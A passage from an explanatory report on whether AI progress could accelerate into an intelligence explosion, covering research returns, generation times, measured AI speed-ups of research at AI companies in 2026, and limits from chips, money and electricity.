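After full automation, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, r above 1 is still enough for acceleration. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps up with that difficulty, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

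The Jones equation can represent a simplified version of this with one extra number, φ (phi). Suppose the ceiling rises by φ per cent whenever efficiency rises by 1 per cent, with φ no higher than 1. Once the ceiling limits research, progress accelerates only if r × φ is above 1. If r is 1.5, for example, φ has to be above two-thirds. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed compute, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Economists have hardly begun to measure how fast the ceiling rises.

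Trammell also gives reasons why automation might greatly raise the ceiling. New AI researchers can start with everything their colleagues know, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. He therefore expects a large jump, but a workforce that keeps growing could still reach the higher ceiling later. He adds that developers could eventually make AI researchers think less alike than members of a human team do.

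### Teams of AI agents

Early experiments with teams of agents have found the duplication that Trammell describes. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents working in parallel kept implementing the same feature unless another agent assigned them different tasks. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that agents that had specialized roles and shared their results produced kernels that took 2 to 28 per cent less time to run than those produced by agents working independently.

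In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four that split the same total budget about equally. The four did better on three tasks, including a programming contest, and equally well on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model. Even the tie is encouraging for parallel work, because four agents running at the same time could spend the budget in roughly a quarter of the time.

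The comparison somewhat favors the four agents, because the single agent got stuck. As its record of past attempts grew, it reasoned less about each new one and made smaller changes. The four agents slowed down too. Tan and colleagues got the best results from a team whose members could see one another's solutions. Three times during the run, the team discarded everything except the best solution so far. On average, it did 10 per cent better than the four independent agents, using the same underlying model. Better organization can therefore improve the best results a group of agents can reach, but a test with four agents is weak evidence of how a million would perform.

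Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents start mostly repeating one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

### The time between generations

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, examines a different delay, the time for one cycle of the feedback loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Ord calls this the generation time. Real AI systems improve in steps, some of which take months, whereas the Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next.

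Two hypothetical companies, both starting with an ability of 1, show why this matters. Company A produces a new generation every three months. The first generation multiplies its ability by two, the second by four, the third by eight, and so on. Company B adds only 1 to its ability with each generation, but each generation takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Company A: months elapsed | Company A: ability | Company B: months elapsed | Company B: ability |
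|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 5.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,024 | 5.63 | 5 |
| 8 | 24 | 69 billion | 5.98 | 9 |

Company A's ability grows extremely fast but is finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations can come before it. Company B fits infinitely many generations into six months, so its ability passes every finite number within that time, even though it looks much weaker than Company A at first. Ord proves that growth in steps has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit, so even huge gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

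No real company could do what Company B does. Company B's fiftieth generation would have to take about 14 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about four metres.

Company A's growth belongs to a class that Ord thinks earlier work neglected, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each period, whereas here the percentage keeps rising. A continuous equation can also produce such growth:

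dA/dt = A × log A

Under this equation the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A rises from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after that. Continuous equations rarely produce accelerating growth without an asymptote, and replacing log A with even a very small power of A would create one. But if improvement comes in steps that cannot become arbitrarily short, accelerating growth never has an asymptote. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third would therefore show that progress was accelerating, but not that it was heading for a mathematical singularity.

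Few forecasters expected a real infinity, so the effect on the growth before it matters more. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, efficiency first doubled after four months and the equation reached infinity after about 31. Suppose instead that the company can use its discoveries only every three months, when a new model is ready. A model a thousand times as efficient as the first then arrives after 30 months instead of 23, and one a million times as efficient after 42 months instead of 29. In month 31, when the continuous equation gives infinity, the model in use is about 1,750 times as efficient as the first.

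### Training runs and ways round them

The most important slow step at present is training a leading model from scratch, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argued that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. Very long runs are unattractive partly because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. If methods improved faster during a takeoff, this disadvantage would grow, and runs might be much shorter than today's.

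Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. They can train it further on particular tasks, give it better tools, or redesign its scaffold, the software that directs its work. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

More efficient training can also save time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that describes its methods as rough, starts from a guess that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. A company could use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace of the whole cycle would then double after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration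 would take only about 20 per cent longer.

That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as research sped up. Forethought also modelled a sudden automation of research. In that scenario, software improves about ten times as fast as today, but the first training run still takes 30 or 100 days. The table gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
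|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long with a 30-day training run and about three times as long with a 100-day run. The model still reaches infinity because it lets training become faster without limit, which Ord considers very unlikely. The model also assumes that developers can shorten training by spreading it across enough chips. If many of the calculations must be done in sequence, extra chips will not help and the delay will be longer.

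AIs that do research could also think much faster than people. Suppose a discovery requires ten ideas, each building on the last, and a person needs a month to find each one. The work takes ten months no matter how many people join, but a machine that thinks 50 times as fast can finish in six days. Faster thinking therefore answers Trammell's objection wherever the steps consist of thinking.

Faster thinking helps much less when researchers are waiting for results. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent several weeks trying to improve a model's design. Queues for chips and training took up about 90 per cent of the time, so an agent that thought infinitely fast would have saved only about a tenth of it. More chips would have shortened the queues, and this was a single agent working on one problem. Still, as machines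 think faster, they will spend a larger share of a project waiting.

### Effect on the timeline

Both objections imply a slower rise after machines can do all AI research, but neither implies that machines will reach that point later. With a minimum generation time, the forecast also no longer reaches infinity.

If every large improvement needs a new training run, a takeoff lasting weeks is very unlikely. Forethought concluded that even ten months would probably be too short for a takeoff unless training runs already took only about a month or developers could make large gains without retraining. A takeoff of about a year remains possible, but it would require short runs, large gains between runs, or an unusually strong feedback loop.

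Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate until generation times stopped shrinking, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. If that steady pace were ten times that of human researchers, AI would make a decade of progress every year. Limits on parallel work might keep the pace well below that, but no one has tested teams large enough to find out.

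## How strong the feedback was in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at AI companies for researchers to start measuring the feedback loop instead of only modelling it. The companies publish figures on how much their own systems contribute. These figures are large and rising quickly, but most don't measure progress in AI.

### What the companies count

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. In September 2026 it was more than 90 per cent, according to Anthropic's securities filing (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). This share doesn't measure how quickly the work went. It could reach 100 per cent without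 saving any time if engineers spent as long instructing and correcting Claude as they used to spend typing.

Code per engineer comes closer to measuring output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives a figure of more than 45 times. If code were a good measure of productivity, the engineers would have become more than five times as productive in three months. No other evidence about the company supports that.

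Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that when code takes less work to write, people ask for code that was not worth writing before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic did not save four years of work, because without Claude nobody would have done it. Engineers also have tasks other than coding, which faster coding does not speed up.

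Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's broadest figure, which covers research and development as a whole. The share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures the share of work AI completed, not how much faster the work went. If that 26 per cent took no human time and the rest went no faster, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast.

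In July 2026, OpenAI announced (as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues) that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot have ended above 100 per cent. The increase suggests that OpenAI considers its coding agents a good use of chips that it could have used for experiments. But compute is an input, so the figure does not measure how much the agents discovered.

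### Asking people how much faster they work

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes most of the extra work people take on because AI makes code easier to write. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers, published in May, found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

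People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on an earlier staff survey. In its review of the report, METR (2026) noted that accurate answers are hard to get, criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence of how much risk there was.

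Even an accurate estimate of how much more researchers get done would overstate the gain in research progress, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, if researchers got four times as much done with the same compute, progress would be only 2.1 times as fast.

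### Three numbers that must multiply to more than 1

Cunningham and eight co-authors used these reports to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

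- **The return to research** is r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. They take it to be about 1.
- **The response of research effort to ability** is how much a better model adds to research effort. They have almost no evidence for its value.
- **The response of ability to efficiency** is how much abler models become when training becomes more efficient. They estimate it at about 6.5.

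The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them. Scores are about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of training compute, and 4.5 is 6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect, since it lets a company get twice as much out of its chips.

The unknown number must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. If efficiency doubles and models gain 4.5 points, a 15 per cent increase per point roughly doubles research effort. With r at 1, that is just enough to produce the next, harder doubling in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

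To estimate the real gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, each point added about 9 per cent (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9 per cent a point, the three numbers multiply to 0.56. If new staff and chips double efficiency once, the better AI brings another 0.56 of a doubling, which in turn brings 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. Progress is then about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but it slows down if the company stops adding staff and chips.

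### How far to trust the calibration

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and it covers only the part of research that people do. It also describes work with Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point gap is between two other models.

The return to research, r, could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1, depending on how fast efficiency is growing, and that range is wide enough to change the answer. To sustain an acceleration, each point would have to add nearly 40 per cent to research productivity if r is 0.4, but only about 7 per cent if r is 2.1, in which case a gain of 9 per cent would be more than enough. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort has recently grown faster than the threefold a year the calculation assumes, which would lower r unless efficiency has also grown faster.

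Cunningham and colleagues regard the 6.5 as the best-measured of the three. But that figure assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods helped large training runs far more than small ones. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the whole calibration very loose and a first draft.

They nevertheless think that the gain per point is rising. A slightly better chatbot does little for a researcher, while a slightly better agent may take over a whole task. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have produced a 19 per cent gain,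 above the threshold.

### Naam's larger gap

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figure of 9 per cent from Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Naam draws on the same model as they do, so the disagreement must come from the numbers that go into it.

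The table shows how much the strength of the feedback depends on the reported gain in productivity. Every row uses 1 for the return to research and 6.5 for the response of ability to efficiency. The rows for METR's survey are calculated as if workers' productivity rose over the same 16 points by as much as they reported.

| Basis | Research effort added per point | How many times stronger the loop must be | Pace compared with no feedback |
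|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain at Anthropic | 9% | 1.8 | 2.3 times |
| The same gain, for labour only | 5% | 3.2 | 1.4 times |
| Twofold gain, top of METR's survey | 4.4% | 3.6 | 1.4 times |
| 1.4-fold gain, bottom of METR's survey | 2.1% | 7.3 | 1.2 times |
| Naam's estimate | 1.5–3% | 5–10 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |

Naam's range thus corresponds to a total gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, where Anthropic's staff reported four.

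Company spending offers another way to estimate the unknown number. Cunningham and colleagues cite data suggesting that a model one point better is as useful as having about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running models, that improvement raises its total research effort by a tenth as much, or 1.5 to 3 per cent, which matches Naam's range. To reach 15 per cent, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running models.

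This method assumes that companies divide their budgets well. If agents have become useful faster than companies have moved chips to them, the budget share is too low and so is the estimate. The speed of OpenAI's shift suggests this may have happened in early 2026. The figure for extra copies is also weak, because it combines studies of different tasks and older models.

Both gaps are plausible. The fourfold gain is almost certainly too high, so the loop probably needed to be more than 1.8 times stronger if the other two numbers are right. But Naam's larger gap is right only if AI added little to research while it was writing most of the code. He says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

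### Whether progress has sped up

If the feedback loop matters, progress should be faster than before. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. The best evidence against him appeared six weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

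METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

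Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less cautious, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

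The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also says that released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR's estimate is still uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces the speed-up to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have doubled in speed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are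 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that even for research skills, models are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

### AI's help or more spending

Faster progress is evidence of a strong feedback loop only if AI caused the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

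Training accounts for only part of a company's spending on chips, and Tadepalli argues that METR's figure leaves out compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy them more chips, because each researcher has more ideas to test. If labour and research compute both reach twice the level their earlier trends would have given, progress doubles in Greenblatt's formula, but labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI is responsible for less than half the acceleration.

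A self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when the supply of chips stops growing. Gains from the chips the company bought therefore don't support the case for one, even if the company bought them because AI had made them more useful.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more sceptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with a new entry on METR's report. The highest scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. The scores of Anthropic's models did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, so Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later.

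This account fits the timing and would explain why the speed-up is smaller when the comparison includes other developers. It explains less well what Anthropic's staff say about their own work, although people exaggerate in surveys. After a one-off gain, scores should rise at a faster but steady rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, while a strengthening feedback loop should make the rate keep increasing. One year of scores is too little to distinguish the two.

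The table's last column gives a rough conversion from speed-up to loop strength. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the loop would have to be about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. If AI caused half of that speed-up, the loop would have to be 3.2 times stronger. If the speed-up was only 1.4-fold and AI caused half, the loop would have to be six times stronger, which is well within Naam's range. These figures assume that AI had no effect before October 2025 and has since had its full effect. If some of the effect is still to come, the loop is stronger than calculated here.

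*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement much like an epidemic, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one other. The equivalent number for AI is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, multiplied by the fraction of it that survives testing and reaches the next model, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The speed of progress alone does not show whether this number is above 1, because a company can still progress very quickly below 1 by spending more, while just above 1 the feedback may amplify improvements so slowly that nobody notices.

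### Data that would settle it

AI companies already have much of the information needed to measure the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they could publish, including:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, and efficiency gains measured at several scales, to show how fast methods are improving and whether the 6.5 is right;
- research spending each year, divided among staff, experiments, data and running models, with an index of how the prices of these inputs have changed;
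- staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well agents, people and mixed teams do on real training problems for the same money;
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to research productivity.

The trials would give the most direct evidence about the unknown number. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare what they achieved. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of 15 per cent, which is difficult when research results vary so much. If they were five points apart, the difference to detect would be roughly a doubling, so the trial could be much smaller. It would also have to count improvements that reached later models, because counting code would repeat the faults of the present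 figures.

Measurements at a single company could miss part of the feedback loop. Burtsev shows that an industry can pass the threshold even if no company in it does, because one company's discovery makes its rivals' research more productive, and some of their discoveries then reach the first company. Discoveries spread through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs.

Companies have a reason to keep the data private. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report such figures to governments and independent auditors, who could assess them without publishing the details.

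### Effect on the timeline

If the feedback loop is still below the threshold, AI progress will not yet keep accelerating without more people and chips, so a self-sustaining takeoff can't start until the loop is stronger. That could happen soon according to the calibration's figures, but Naam's figures imply that AI would first have to become several times more useful to research for each point it gains.

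A weak feedback loop can still bring a takeoff closer. Suppose a forecaster used the pace of progress before October 2025 to predict that machines would match human AI researchers in four years. If the pace really has doubled and stays there, it will take two years instead.

The evidence from 2026 is less informative about what would happen once machines did all the research. It comes from companies where people still chose the problems and supervised the agents, and where a better model could speed up only part of the work. If research were fully automated, every gain in efficiency would enlarge the whole workforce, so a feedback loop that was too weak in 2026 could become strong enough, provided that r was above 1 and compute for experiments did not run short.

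## Money, chips and electricity

If AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for progress to sustain itself, rapid progress depends on a growing supply of chips, the money to buy them and the electricity to run them. The computation used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Part of that growth came from better chips, but much of it came from spending that rose far faster than any economy grows. Spending cannot keep rising that fast indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed the economy's entire output.

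### A budget that triples every year

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table shows what would happen if the budget kept tripling while US economic output stayed at about $32 trillion a year.

| Year | Budget | Share of US output |
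|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| 2027 | $150 billion | 0.5% |
| 2028 | $450 billion | 1.4% |
| 2029 | $1.35 trillion | 4.2% |
| 2030 | $4.05 trillion | 13% |
| 2031 | $12.2 trillion | 38% |
| 2032 | $36.5 trillion | 114% |

The budget passes 1 per cent of output after about 1.7 years and 10 per cent after about 3.8. Even if output grew by 5 per cent a year, the budget would pass both levels in the same calendar years. A company that started with a tenth of OpenAI's budget would reach each level only about two years later.

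For a while, an AI company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

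Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres approached $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of US output. Narrower measures give lower figures. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, puts the capital spending of five cloud companies at about 2 per cent. Epoch AI's figure is 1.4 per cent, because it counts only investment within the United States and leaves out the ordinary growth in computer purchases. Once the leading companies have taken most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require worldwide spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

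### Chips, memory and power

Growth in chip supply has already slowed. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, while each dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing power than the year before. If spending stopped rising, the capacity added each quarter would take about 2.6 years to double instead of nine months. The total stock of chips would still grow, because companies would add new chips faster than they retired old ones.

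Individual data centres have grown even faster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. Its September 2026 ranking put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, with about 946 megawatts for its computers. If the record for power kept doubling at that rate, one site would draw about 30 gigawatts by late 2030. All the world's AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by the state of New York.

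The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that compute for leading models could keep growing at its recent rate until around 2030 without reaching fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy production. It says experts disagree about what happens after that. Temporary shortages can come sooner. The US Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, as an emerging constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, although chips usually get cheaper.

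Power and chips are separate constraints. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American companies have better access to chips but need sites with large power connections and permits. These take years to arrange, even where nobody opposes them.

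### Revenues, losses and the fall in AI shares

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information combines this estimate with a McKinsey projection of demand in 2030 to get a total investment of almost $7 trillion, and argues that capital is replacing chips as the main bottleneck.

Until recently the largest cloud companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to cover the difference.

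The AI developers depend on outside money even more. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune (December 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

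Investors became more nervous that autumn. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

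Falling share prices are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do, but they affect how much compute companies can buy. A company whose shares have lost a quarter of their value must sell a third more of them to raise the same amount.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

On 29 November, Quiggin republished an argument he first made on the blog Crooked Timber in 2005. It concerns the elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage by which its use rises when its price falls by 1 per cent. As computation gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

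Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, so it falls about a thousandfold in 20 years. Suppose also that computing starts at 1 per cent of the economy and total output stays the same.

| Elasticity | Computation bought | Total spending | Computing's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 1/32 as much | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 500 times | Half | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 times | Unchanged | 1% |
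| 1.1 | 2,000 times | Twice as much | 2% |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times | 32 times | 32% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. If it is 1.5, digital technology takes over one activity after another, and each then improves at the pace of computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress rose from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990. He called this a knife-edge because computing keeps a constant share of the economy only if the elasticity is exactly 1.

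He thought there might be a reason for the elasticity to stay near 1. In weather forecasting, steady improvements require exponential growth in computation. Suppose each doubling of a forecaster's computation is worth another $1 million a year to her. When the price halves, she can buy twice as much for the same money and gain $1 million a year. Buying four times as much would double her spending for only another $1 million a year. She therefore spends the same sum however cheap computation becomes, which is an elasticity of 1. AI models resemble this case, since each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points to a model's score on the Epoch index. Spending on training can keep rising only if each extra point is worth more than the last.

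In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the longer version of the argument, Quiggin judged the elasticity to be "a bit greater than one, but not a lot". The table shows that computing's share grows slowly when the elasticity is just above one, taking 20 years to double at 1.1. But AI is getting cheaper much faster than computers did. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the ninefold rate, the cost falls a thousandfold in a little over three years.

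OpenAI's revenue gives a rough estimate of the elasticity. If its prices fell ninefold over a year in which revenue almost tripled, customers bought about 27 times as much, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. If prices fell 900-fold, the figure is about 1.2. Both estimates are probably too high, because the models also improved and more people learned to use them. In October and November, revenue apparently stayed level while prices kept falling, which implies an elasticity of about 1, though two months is a very short period.

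Quiggin now thinks that if AI transforms only a few fields, investors will lose most of the money they put into the largest data centres, and construction will stop abruptly. The finished data centres would remain, so AI companies could probably rent chips cheaply for several years, but the companies' compute would no longer grow as fast as it has recently.

### How long a slowdown would delay AI

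Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later AI would reach given levels of ability if compute grew more slowly. They measured ability by METR's 50 per cent time horizon. Their model assumes that a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency follows the Jones equation with compute for experiments in place of researchers. In the long run, this gives:

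growth of horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here s is the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Compute counts twice because companies use it both to train larger models and to run more experiments, which improve efficiency.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. At these values, each doubling of compute produces about 0.9 of a doubling in the horizon. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

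They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth continues at roughly the old pace until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, models reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If models have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

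To test the value of s, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in the amount of compute. Horizons rose fairly steadily with compute but levelled off slightly at the largest amounts. If that levelling off is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon, for example, comes seven years late instead of two.

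The model assumes that a shortage of researchers does not limit research, so it excludes the possibility that automated researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Its results describe the effect of a slowdown if automated researchers cannot do this. If the faster pace since 2024 continued, AI models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone.

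The economist Basil Halperin addresses the same problem in *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*, which was still forthcoming in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, summarize the concern that productivity may grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research. Halperin's subtitle suggests that forecasters who take this limit seriously should expect later dates.

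### Where more compute could come from

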